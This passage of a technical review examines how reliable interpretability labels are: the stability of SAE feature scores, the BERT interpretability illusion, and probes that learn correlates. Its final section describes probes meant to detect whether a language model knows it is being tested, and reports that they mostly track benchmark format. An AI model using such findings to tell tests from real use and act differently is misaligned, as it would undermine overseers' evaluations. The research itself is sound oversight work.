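If the set accounts for 95 of the 100 runs and c\* is not in it, c\* won at most five. That would be practically impossible if the runs were independent and c\* had at least a 95% chance of winning each one.

The paper's formula gives a different answer. In the main text, the guaranteed probability is

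the sum over i from 0 to 4 of (100 choose i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁻ⁱ

This is the probability of at most four *wrong* runs, which is 0.44 when p is 0.05. The appendix is meant to prove the same formula but swaps p and 1 − p, which gives the probability of at most four *right* runs, practically zero. In both versions, the guarantee gets weaker as the set accounts for more runs, and it reaches zero when the set accounts for all 100. That can't be correct, since adding labels to a set can't make it less likely to contain c\*. The proof seems to go wrong where it adds up the wrong end of the probability distribution. Correcting this would make the sum run from 0 to 94 wrong runs, and the guarantee would be almost 100%.

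Even the corrected guarantee would be far too optimistic, because the limit p applies to a fresh dataset, and all 100 resamples come from the same one. If the wrong label happens to win on the original dataset, it will win on most of the resamples too, and running more of them won't help. A resample is also less reliable than a fresh dataset, because it has the sampling error of the original as well as its own.

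The assumption about the lead also limits how useful the theorem is. If c\* leads by enough to make p small, a single run on the full dataset will probably find it, so a set is unnecessary. A set would be useful when two labels are almost tied, but the theorem guarantees nothing in that case. The theorem also doesn't apply if the right label is missing from the candidates.

The set is still useful as a measure of stability, which is a more modest goal. *Stabilizing black-box model selection with the inflated argmax* (2024) makes this distinction for statistical models, where a method can return a stable set that isn't guaranteed to contain the best model. It also points out that picking the most frequent winner across resamples does not guarantee stability, because a small change in the data can still reverse a near-tie. *Building a stable classifier with the inflated argmax* (2024) solves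 this for classifiers by returning more than one class when the top classes are close. The sets returned before and after a small change in the data will then usually share a class.

### Ties without disagreement

Some rivals are only different wordings of the same label. If "floods" wins 50 bootstrap runs and "flooding" wins 48, the winner has almost no margin, even though both labels mean the same thing. Researchers should merge such labels before they calculate a margin.

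*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses three language models to label each SAE feature. A program splits the labels into phrases, groups those with similar meanings and calculates a consensus score. Each model's phrases have a total weight of 1. A phrase counts in full if its group includes phrases from all three models, by half if it includes two, and not at all if it includes only one. The score is the total divided by three. If two models write synonyms and the third writes something unrelated, the total is ½ + ½ + 0, and the score is 0.33. Kim and colleagues warn that models can also agree because they share biases.

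Grouping labels by meaning can merge too many of them. "Rivers" and "rivers in flood" are close in meaning, but one is clearly better for U. A safer rule is to merge two labels only if they make the same prediction on nearly all the inputs that at least one of them covers. Inputs that neither covers should not count, because with them included, "rivers" and "rivers in flood" agree on 99.6% of passages and would be merged.

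Nested labels, such as "dog", "pet" and "animal", can tie for a different reason. If the only pets in a dataset are dogs, "dog" and "pet" make identical predictions. A few pictures of cats could separate them, but more images of the same kind would not. Where no such inputs are available, the evidence supports only a label like "dogs, and perhaps other pets", because "dog" implies that the unit ignores cats, "pet" implies that it doesn't, and nobody has tested either claim.

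Some apparent rivals describe different parts of a unit's behaviour. "Knitting patterns" has an IoU of only 0.19 for U, so someone who kept only the top-ranked label would discard it, yet adding it to "rivers in flood" raises the score. Han and colleagues' agent avoids this mistake by keeping every label that passes its tests. A simple check is to combine the leading label with each of the others and see whether the score on fresh data improves.

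A label can also beat all its rivals for one unit and still fit many other units just as well. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 SAE features that researchers had labelled by hand. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82% of them shared a label with at least one other feature. The researchers had labelled 101 features "plural nouns". Some of this overlap is harmless, because the features came from two models and many layers, and several layers may well represent plural nouns. But the researchers' notes show that some of the "plural nouns" features were more specific, including one that activated in algebra and another that activated in scientific contexts.

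McCann proposes a score that would expose labels that fit several similar features equally well. For each feature, a program finds the eight others with the most similar activations. It then picks pairs of texts, in which one text activates the feature but not one of these neighbours, and the other does the reverse. A scorer should find that the label fits the first text better. If "plural nouns" describes both features equally well, it will score about 0.5, while "plural nouns in algebra" could score higher. McCann has not tested the score on real features. He also suggests a correction that needs less computation, which divides a label's ordinary score by the number of features that share it. Small changes in wording would defeat this correction, because "plural noun" and "plural nouns" would count as different labels.

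### When to report several labels, or none

Researchers who withhold labels usually do so because the score is low, without considering how far the label beats its rivals. The suggested cut-off for CLIP-Dissect's similarity score is 0.16. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) replaced it with the average score in each layer in *From Colors to Classes*, because scores depend on the images and the list of concepts. In the vision transformers they studied, about 320 of the 768 neurons in each layer kept their labels. Using the average makes layers easier to compare, but it can't show that a label is good, because many neurons would score above average even in a layer where every label was poor.

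*Concept-Monitor* (2023) also uses a similarity cut-off, and notes that researchers have to adjust it for each labelling method. Several cut-offs gave the same conclusions about which layers were easier to interpret, but with a very high one, no neurons counted as interpretable.

Another common rule is to search the web for new pictures of the concept and confirm the label if at least 80% of them activate the neuron. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023) confirmed labels for 20 neurons with this kind of test. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024) used the same 80% threshold but called it "somewhat arbitrary". In its main example, 89% of the pictures found with the search term "cross walk" activated the neuron.

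The rule does lead researchers to withhold labels. In *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026), only 32 of 64 neurons passed. Of these, 29 were also significantly more active on pictures of their own concept than on other pictures. One neuron passed with the label "snowy mountain" because 95% of snowy mountain pictures activated it, but so did 53% of other pictures. The label has high precision but is probably much too narrow. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) reports the percentage of other pictures that activate the neuron for each label and calls it the "error margin", but this does not measure the label's lead over other labels.

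None of these rules requires a lead over the next best label, though Knauer and Rodner's selectivity test comes closest. Under a rule that did, researchers could merge synonyms and then rescore the leading labels on fresh inputs. They would report a single label if it fits well and beats each remaining rival in a paired test. If several labels fit well and none beats all the others, they would report them all, along with the kinds of input on which the labels differ. If even the best label fits poorly, they would report none, however large its lead. They would still have to decide what counts as fitting well.

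That last decision may affect a large share of SAE features. Kim and colleagues had three experts sort 16,384 features of Gemma 2 9B with the help of a classifier trained on their judgements. The experts categorised 43–46% of the features as activating on mixed examples with no coherent pattern. The researchers also sorted the features by their scores alone and compared the results with one author's careful judgements of 233 features. This automatic rule accepted 58% of the features without a coherent pattern as well explained. Its cut-off was an average score of 0.35, below the 0.5 that guessing should give, so a stricter rule might have done better.

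The 43–46% figure is uncertain. Each expert finished judging only about 100 features, and the classifier sorted nearly all the rest. On the 233 features, the experts' judgements had average F1 scores of 0.60–0.65 across the categories, compared with 0.23–0.29 for the classifier's. The experts also disagreed about how strict to be, mainly when deciding whether a feature was well explained or had no pattern.

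## Does the verdict survive new data and a new explainer?

The bootstrap resamples a single dataset, so it can't show whether a different dataset would have produced a different label. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that changing the dataset could completely change what a unit seemed to mean.

### The interpretability illusion

BERT's final layer produces a list of 768 numbers for each sentence, and the researchers treated each entry as a neuron. They looked for a pattern in the ten sentences that activated each neuron most. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia were historical statements that began with a date, and those from novels described people taking something out of a pocket or a briefcase. Any one of these datasets, used alone, would have led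 to a convincing label.

Neuron 221 was not unusual. Annotators judged sets of ten sentences from four text collections, without knowing whether a set was a unit's top ten or a random sample. The neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets for neurons, 27 of 33 for random directions, and only 4 of 29 for random sentences. Random directions produced patterns about as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern in the top ten is poor evidence that a neuron has a meaning of its own.

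This is partly because BERT gives similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings, and because each text collection occupies its own region. Even a simple linear classifier can therefore tell the collections apart. Villages on a map show a similar effect. People in the ten northernmost villages of Italy mostly speak German, and people in the ten northernmost villages of Spain mostly speak Galician. Each list has a clear pattern because neighbouring villages usually share a language, not because "north" means German or Galician.

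Bolukbasi and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing the distances between a unit's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. The two sets overlapped more when annotators had found a pattern (0.026) than when they hadn't (0.010). Both overlaps are small on a scale that goes up to 1, so closeness may explain only part of the illusion. The annotators also contributed to it, since some found patterns almost three times as often as others.

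Some meanings did hold in all four collections. The researchers divided each neuron's activations into five levels and checked whether common words became steadily more or less frequent from one level to the next. In any single collection, 23–30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, but only 1.9% showed it in all four. Fewer than one pair in ten million would do so by chance, so chance doesn't explain the 1.9%. Still, most patterns found in one collection did not carry over to the others.

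The illusion may be weaker for other units. The entries that Bolukbasi and colleagues studied are not neurons in Elhage and colleagues' stricter sense, and there may be little reason for a single entry to mean anything. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons that promote one specific next word are less prone to the illusion, because their role should be the same in any context. The strongest examples for these neurons also came from at least two parts of the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. But a neuron that reached its maximum in only one kind of text could still mislead.

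Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) found a similar problem in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*. They ran Network Dissection twice on a scene classifier, each time with a different image collection from Broden. Of 123 neurons, 60 got very different labels. For example, neuron 239 was labelled "pool table" with one collection and "horse" with the other.

A polysemantic unit would also get different labels from different collections. On a collection of craft blogs, the flood unit U would look like a knitting unit. Ramaswamy and colleagues doubt that this explains their result, because the label from one collection usually had an IoU below 0.04 on the other. But a concept that is rare in a collection covers few pixels there, so its IoU can be low even if the neuron detects it. Dogs appear in 12% of the images in one collection and 0.5% in the other.

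### Changing one choice at a time

Sinie van der Ben and three co-authors measured how well scores for SAE features hold up in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, a paper from July 2026. They studied one layer each of Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model, and used four scores: simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. They varied four choices separately:

- **Corpus:** the Pile, which was also the training data for both models' SAEs; C4, a collection of web pages; Wikipedia; or code from GitHub.
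- **Draw:** five random selections of ten examples from the 100 that activate a feature most.
- **Explainer:** Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini, with the same examples.
- **Wording:** the original label or one of three paraphrases.

Each change of corpus, draw or explainer also led to a new label. Gemini Flash scored all of them.

The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation (ICC):

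ICC = variance between features ÷ (variance between features + variance within features)

Variance between features comes from lasting differences, such as one feature always scoring higher than another, while variance within features comes from changes in a feature's score from run to run. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is 1 if every feature keeps its score, and 0 if one run's scores don't help predict the next run's. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, explain that unwanted variation exceeds the variation of interest when the ICC is below 0.5.

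Here is an invented example with four features, one first run and two possible second runs.

| Feature | First run | Second run, reliable | Second run, unreliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

With the reliable second run, the ICC is 0.92. With the unreliable one, it is −0.32, although the average is exactly the same.

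The next table gives the ICCs from the study, with Pythia first and Apertus second.

| Choice varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

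Simulation scores hardly depended on a label's wording, but they were completely unreliable across draws of examples. Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases, which may have made the scores more consistent, but the ICC for Pythia was still 0.80 when GPT-4o-mini wrote them. Detection was the most reliable score overall, but not the most reliable across draws. For every score except fuzzing, changing the explainer reduced reliability less than changing the examples.

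Fuzzing was unreliable whatever the researchers varied. But this version of the test barely worked, since its average score was only 0.51–0.57 throughout the study and guessing gives 0.5. The study doesn't show that Paulo and colleagues' version, which had a median score of 0.76, is equally unreliable.

### A problem with the draws

The researchers interpret the negative ICCs as rankings that are "less consistent than chance". But a share of variance can't be negative, and Liljequist and colleagues explain that a negative ICC is a bad estimate. They also warn against using this version of the ICC when whole runs shift up or down.

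The average simulation scores for Pythia's five draws were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12. With more than 200 features, luck with individual features would typically move an average by only about 0.02. The averages for Apertus were almost the same, and in the same order: 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13. Something that affected all the features must have changed between draws. The program may have reused the same five random seeds for every feature, so that each draw took examples from the same places in every feature's list.

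A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations removes these shifts and gives an ICC of about 0.12 for Pythia and 0.04 for Apertus. With ICCs this low, the rankings of individual features are still very unreliable, but part of the variation that the study attributes to random draws probably has another cause.

### Do the same features come out on top?

Researchers often want only the features with the highest scores, for example to study them by hand. The study therefore also compares the top k features from different runs:

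overlap = features in both lists ÷ features in at least one list

lift = overlap ÷ overlap expected by chance

For two top-k lists drawn from N features, the overlap expected by chance is about k ÷ (2N − k). Suppose two runs score the same 250 features, and their top tens share four features. The lists contain 16 different features, so the overlap is 4 ÷ 16, or 0.25. The overlap expected by chance is 10 ÷ 490, or about 0.02, so the lift (the actual overlap divided by the overlap expected by chance) is about 12. A lift of 1 would mean the lists agree no more than expected by chance, and identical lists would have a lift of 49.

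For simulation, the lift of the top ten across wordings was 28 for Pythia and 44 for Apertus. Across draws it was only 0.8 and 1.0, so a feature that reached the top ten in one draw was no more likely than any other to reach it in the next. The shifts in the averages can't explain this, because lift depends only on the ranking.

Averages can hide this problem, as in the example with four features. Pythia's average detection score was between 0.66 and 0.69 on all four corpora, but the ICC was only 0.15. One Pythia feature got nearly the same label, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, in all five draws, but its simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73, 0.50, −0.01 and −0.18. Getting the same label repeatedly is therefore not enough to show that the label's score is reliable.

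Unstable ratings can be a bigger problem for picking individual features than for comparing SAEs. *ScopeSAE* compares SAEs by their average rating over 100 random features, and an average can be stable even if the individual ratings aren't. Someone who picks the ten best features from such a list relies on the individual ratings.

### Pipeline choices and SAE design

Even averages may be weak evidence of which type of SAE is better. The researchers compared three types and estimated how much of the variance in scores came from the type and how much from each of the four choices. For simulation on Pythia, draws accounted for 50%, the corpus for 38%, the explainer for 5%, wording for 4% and the type of SAE for 2%. (The paper's main text gives 59% for draws, but its conclusion is the same.) The type of SAE accounted for 15% for detection on Apertus and at most 3% in every other case.

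In that exception, one type of SAE averaged a detection score of 0.70 and the other two averaged 0.62. But in the experiment that compared explainers, the first type also averaged only 0.62, apparently with the same corpus and explainer, so even this gap may not be due to the SAE. The results show that comparisons of this kind are too noisy to detect modest differences, so they don't establish that all types are equally good.

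### Specialised features or noise?

A feature may be useful in one domain and almost meaningless in another, and its score should then change with the corpus. A low ICC across corpora therefore doesn't have to mean that the scores are bad.

Labels from different corpora are sometimes compatible. For one Pythia feature, the explainer produced labels about bacteria and infection on the Pile, diseases on Wikipedia, and computer viruses on GitHub, with simulation scores between 0.69 and 0.88. A broader label about viruses and infections might cover all three, but it would be hard to think of after looking at only one corpus.

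Other labels seem to describe the corpus more than the feature. Three of the four features the researchers discuss in detail got nearly the same label on GitHub, about comments in assembly language (a low-level programming language), though they come from two different models. On the Pile, one of the three had a label about descriptions of products and services, and the other two had labels about titles and headings. Like neuron 221, one of the title features had a different convincing label on each corpus, scoring 0.68 with its label on the Pile and 0.82 with its assembly label on GitHub.

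The researchers argue that specialisation can't be the whole explanation, because scores were also unreliable between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text. This is a good test, but they report a lift of 0.68 for the top ten on these two corpora, which is impossible for a single pair of lists. The lift would be 0 if the lists shared no features and over 1.9 if they shared one. The figure matches the paper's average for Pythia over all the corpora, so it isn't clear how badly this pair disagreed.

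A label can also become useless if its feature disappears when the SAE is retrained from a different random starting point. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) estimates the probability that each feature will reappear, and reports that the labels alone help to predict it. Some features that are unlikely to reappear still help the SAE to rebuild the model's activations, so they aren't necessarily meaningless.

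### A check for stability

The researchers propose a check that others can run before they rely on a set of scores:

1. Choose one thing to vary. Random draws are the default, because they are cheap to repeat and often cause the most instability.
2. Repeat the whole evaluation several times and change nothing else.
3. Calculate the ICC. If it is below 0.5, treat the scores as unreliable.
4. Calculate the lift for the top k features. If it is close to 1, the same features are unlikely to come out on top again. The suggested minimum is 2.

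The minimum lift is too low for short lists. With 250 features, two top-ten lists that share just one feature have a lift of 2.6 and would pass. For the top 50, a lift of 2 means the lists share about 18 features, which is a more useful standard.

Passing the check doesn't show that a label is true, because the study measures only reliability. A rule that always predicts activation on a snippet's middle token might get similar scores in every run without using the label. The study is also narrow, with one scorer, one layer per model and at most 267 features per experiment, and nobody seems to have published a replication as of early December 2026.

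The check is for scores, but researchers could adapt it to a choice between two labels. They would score both labels on the same inputs, repeat this with several new draws and corpora, and count how often the same label scores higher. They should also have a second explainer write its own label from new examples, and compare that label with the other two. If "rivers in flood" scored higher than "rivers" on news, novels and web pages, that would be much stronger evidence for it than a large margin on one of them.

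The researchers also list what every paper should report:

- the corpus, with its size and subject matter
- the number of activating examples and how the researchers chose them
- the number of draws
- the explainer's name and version
- at least one measure of stability, such as the ICC or lift.

The list leaves out the scorer, which the study never varied. Paulo and colleagues found that changing the scorer hardly affected median fuzzing and detection scores, but scorers can disagree about individual features even when the median is stable.

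Evidence from medicine suggests that a verdict should also be checked with a new scorer. Dinc and Ardic (2026), in *Systematic Scoring Differences in Large Language Model–Based Clinical Benchmarking Reveal Evaluator-Dependent Divergence*, had two language models grade the same answers to 40 clinical cases with the same rubric. The intraclass correlation between the two graders, a measure of their agreement, was 0.15. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave one model's answers 431 points out of 480, while GPT-4o gave them 273. Many of those answers addressed the wrong case, and Claude tended to give them partial credit for sound medical reasoning, while GPT-4o gave almost none. Two scorers could disagree in the same way about a label that describes a feature's general topic but not the specific words that activate it.

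## What does a linear probe detect?

Researchers choose a linear probe's label and then train its direction to match, so they should expect a high score. That score is weaker evidence for the label than the same score would be for a neuron, because nobody adjusted the neuron to fit its label.

The main risk in naming a probe after the chosen property is that the probe may instead detect something else that tends to occur with that property in the training data.

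### How researchers train a probe

Most probes use logistic regression. From a layer's activations **h**, the probe calculates

P(property is present) = σ(**w** · **h** + b), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The vector **w** holds one weight for each entry of **h**, and b is a constant. The probability is 0.88 when **w** · **h** + b is 2, and 0.12 when it is −2. Training adjusts **w** and b to lower the average of −ln(probability given to the correct answer). A simpler method skips this training and sets **w** to the average activations with the property minus the average without it. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) includes this method among its probes for deception.

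A perfect score on the training examples is weak evidence that a probe detects its concept. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained probes for 148 visual concepts in a ResNet-50, using 50 images with each concept and 50 without. Each image gives far more activations than there are training images, which makes a perfect fit easy, and every probe classified all its training images correctly. On new images, the average accuracy was 81%. But new images from the same collection usually contain the same correlates of the concept, so testing on them can't rule out that a probe detects a correlate instead.

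### Learning a correlate

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained a probe to tell ChatGPT's writing from people's, using the activations on each text's last token, and it reached an AUROC of 0.975. They then ran it on more than 2.5 million tokens of ordinary text, where it was most active on punctuation. In the training data, ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop and people's more often in a space. It isn't clear how much of the 0.975 comes from this difference, but retesting the probe with the final punctuation and spaces removed from every text would help to show that.

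Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tried to measure how much probes rely on correlates in general. For a concept such as "horse", they did the following:

1. Train an ordinary probe for horses.
2. Collect 50 images that contain no horse but that the probe classifies as horses.
3. Train a second probe to tell these from other images without horses.
4. Test both probes on new images with and without horses.

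The second probe was trained without any pictures of horses. Across the 148 concepts, probes trained this way averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for ordinary probes. The two kinds of probe had directions for the same concept with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, while the directions for "sink" and "toilet" had a similarity of 0.44. The researchers conclude that much of the ordinary probes' accuracy comes from correlates of the concept.

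This conclusion is too strong, because the second probe was trained on images selected using the first. Suppose the first probe detected only horses and made random errors. Its false positives would still have unusually high values along its direction, and the second probe would learn a similar direction from them. The experiment does show that a probe can reach high accuracy without a single training example of the concept.

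### Control tasks

A probe can also succeed by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. Such a probe could learn that "walk" is usually a verb without using any information about grammar. Their test has three steps:

1. Give every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and use it wherever that word occurs. "Walk" might always count as an adjective.
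2. Train a probe of the same design to predict these random answers, which it can only memorise word by word.
3. Subtract its accuracy from the original probe's. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

| Probe | Accuracy, real task | Accuracy, random task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| With a hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

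The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden neurons can memorise nearly anything, so its accuracy is the weakest evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may have the higher accuracy only because it makes each word's identity easier to read.

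Critics object that the random task is a poor match for the real one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same answer in the random task, so the best strategy there is pure memorisation, which isn't true of grammar. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74% on the random task and so looked the least selective, although the paper's other tests suggested that it was the least able to learn a task by itself. Accuracy on the random task depends on how clearly the activations identify each word, as well as on the probe's capacity to memorise.

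A more serious limit is that a probe can have high selectivity while detecting only a correlate of the target property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* takes high selectivity to mean that the activations really encode the target property. But suppose the probe for ChatGPT's writing relied entirely on final full stops. If we assigned each text a random answer instead, full stops wouldn't help the probe predict the answers for new texts, and its accuracy would fall to about 50%. The probe would have high selectivity, but it would be detecting full stops rather than ChatGPT's writing.

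Researchers who suspect that a probe is detecting a particular correlate can build a control for it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will work when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. To test this, one control shuffles the labels for whether each state worked, but only among states at the same position, so a probe trained on them can use position and nothing else. The real probes had a higher AUROC than the control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detect something besides position.

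### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how hard a property is to learn from the activations, as well as how accurate the final probe is. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations but only Alice has the correct answers, which she sends to Bob in as few bits as possible. In one version of the method, the online code, she sends them in blocks. Both of them train the same probe on the answers sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block. The total is

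L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ (probability the probe gives to each later answer)

where K is the number of possible answers and t₁ is the size of the first block, which Alice sends without a probe.

Suppose a message encodes 40 yes-or-no answers. The first ten take one bit each. A probe trained on those ten gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8 for each of the next ten, which take 3.2 bits in total. After retraining on all 20, it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.95 for each of the last 20, which take another 1.5 bits. The whole message takes 14.7 bits. It would take 40 bits if the probe had learned nothing useful and always gave a probability of 0.5.

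On ELMo's word embeddings, a probe was more accurate on Hewitt and Liang's random task (96.3%) than on the real one (93.7%). Description length gave a more sensible result, with 173,000 bits for the real task and 302,000 for the random one. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probe designs. Accuracy was higher on the random task with eight of the designs, but description length was shorter for the real task with all ten.

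They also compared ELMo with a version whose weights above the embeddings were random. For part of speech, first-layer accuracy was only slightly higher with the trained weights (97.8%) than with the random ones (95.7%), but the description length was about a third shorter (192,000 bits compared with 294,000). Their second method, which counts the bits needed to describe the probe itself, usually gave similar results. One exception was a task about which phrases refer to the same thing, where it gave a slightly shorter description length for ELMo's random second layer than for the trained one.

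A short description rules out a probe that succeeds only by memorising a lot, but the probe may still rely on an easy correlate of the property it is meant to detect, such as whether the text ends in a full stop. That correlate is simple to learn from a few examples, so a probe that relied on it would get an excellent score.

### Retraining against random examples

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, use probes to test whether a concept affects an image classifier's decisions. Their method is called TCAV, for "testing with concept activation vectors". To study stripes and zebras, they train a linear classifier to separate striped images from random ones and take its direction, **v**. For each zebra picture x, they calculate

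S(x) = ∇h(x) · **v**

where ∇h(x) is the gradient of the zebra output with respect to the layer's activations. If S(x) is positive, a small step along **v** raises the zebra output. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which this is true, so 80 out of 100 would give 0.8.

Even a meaningless set of images produces a direction and a score. Kim and colleagues therefore typically train the classifier 500 times, each time with a new batch of random images, and use a t-test to check whether the scores differ from 0.5 on average. In one layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, the concept "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed this test.

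The test rules out results that depend on one lucky batch of random images. But every run uses the same images of the concept, so if all the striped images showed clothing, all 500 directions might partly represent clothing. The p-value is also a poor measure of the size of the effect, because with enough runs even an average score of 0.51 could be significantly different from 0.5.

### Probes that use only a few neurons

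A sparse probe may use at most k neurons. This limit makes the probe less able to memorise and shows where in the network to look. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* applies the method to over 100 properties in seven Pythia models. Trying every set of k neurons would take too long, so one of its procedures trains a probe, keeps the neurons with the largest weights, retrains on those, and repeats until k are left. For small k, another algorithm finds a set that is provably the best. With k = 1, the result is a single neuron with a proposed label.

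The choice of negative examples affects which neuron scores highest. Suppose the property is "politician". If the negatives are names of other people, a neuron for politics in general will score as well as one for politicians. If the negatives are random words, a neuron for people will score well, since few random words name anyone.

Labels often changed when the researchers examined more data. Several neurons seemed to detect athletes in particular sports, but when the researchers averaged each neuron's activation over every token in the vocabulary, they found that most of these neurons responded to all words about the sport. The "hockey" neuron seemed to be about Canada. Another neuron had an F1 above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations in the raw data. The rest were section headings, which the randomly sampled negative examples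 had rarely included.

Precision and recall can help us choose a better label. A neuron found by probing for passive verbs activated on all of them, but also on neighbouring prepositions and some other participles. The label "passive verb" therefore has high precision but low recall, as defined here, and is too narrow. Another neuron, found by probing for verbs, didn't activate on passive ones, so the label "verb" is too broad.

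A property that needs several neurons is harder to interpret. If one neuron detects athletes poorly but five together detect them well, the five may all be polysemantic, or each may detect one sport. Checking whether they activate together can distinguish these cases, since a footballer's name should activate only one of the sport neurons. This check can't identify every combination, because a model might represent "living female footballer" with separate neurons for "living", "female" and "footballer", all active at once.

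### SAE features against ordinary probes

If SAE features correspond to the model's own concepts, probes built from them should need less data and be less likely to learn correlates of a concept instead of the concept itself. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline was on the front page. For each task, they chose the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared these probes with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression on the raw activations.

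The study compared test scores with and without SAE probes among the available methods. To avoid picking winners after the fact, the best method for each task was chosen on validation data, and only that method was scored on test data. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe was chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. Including them also gave no meaningful average improvement when data was scarce or the classes were unbalanced. In a direct comparison on data with wrong labels, SAE probes did no better than logistic regression.

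SAE probes also tended to do worse when the test data differed from the training data. One feature, labelled as mentions of living rooms or parlours, had an AUROC above 0.99 for the phrase "living room" in English sentences, but only 0.64 on French translations. The feature didn't activate on the French phrase, so its label was too broad.

Earlier work by Anthropic found a small advantage for SAE probes, but Kantamneni and colleagues suspect that the baseline in that work was too weak. When they let SAE probes use every token in a text, as Anthropic had done, the share of tasks on which SAE probes beat ordinary probes limited to the last token rose from 2% to 20%. The share fell to 9% when the ordinary probes could also use every token.

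The sparse autoencoder features did make some correlates easier to spot. The best feature for detecting ChatGPT's writing activated mainly on full stops and other punctuation, which is how the researchers discovered the problem. The feature's automatic label, "statistical or numerical data and measurements", would have hidden it. Another feature had an AUROC of about 0.99 on three news-topic tasks, apparently because it tracked the length of the text.

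### Separating a property from its correlates

The most direct way to test a probe's label is to run the probe on inputs that have the property without its usual correlates, or the reverse. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, did this for probes that are supposed to detect whether a language model is being tested. Researchers usually train these probes on benchmark questions and ordinary user prompts. Benchmarks have a rigid format, such as multiple choice, so a probe could learn to detect the format instead.

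*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) gives some evidence that its probe detected more than simple correlates of evaluation. The probe had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.58 for a classifier based on prompt length and 0.60 for one that counted special characters. The paper concludes that the probe had learned meaningful features of evaluation, but it may still have relied on other aspects of the prompts' format, which these comparisons don't test.

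Devbunova varied context and format separately, which gave four groups of prompts. A standard probe for Llama 3.1 8B was trained on only the first and third groups in the table, with prompt lengths matched. A second probe was trained on all four, so format no longer predicted the correct answer. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe classified as a test.

| Prompts | Context | Format | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four |
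|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | test | benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | test | casual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real user prompts | use | casual | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User prompts rewritten as benchmark questions | use | benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe detects format. Rewriting the user prompts in a formal style without changing their format had almost no effect, so the probe isn't detecting formality.

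Devbunova's conclusion that the second probe learned the underlying concept is less certain, because the probe's test prompts came from the same four sources as its training prompts. It could have learned to recognise the sources. It correctly classified the opening line of every dialogue, even though such a line may contain nothing to show that it belongs to a test. It also classified all 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as ordinary use, although those are tests too.

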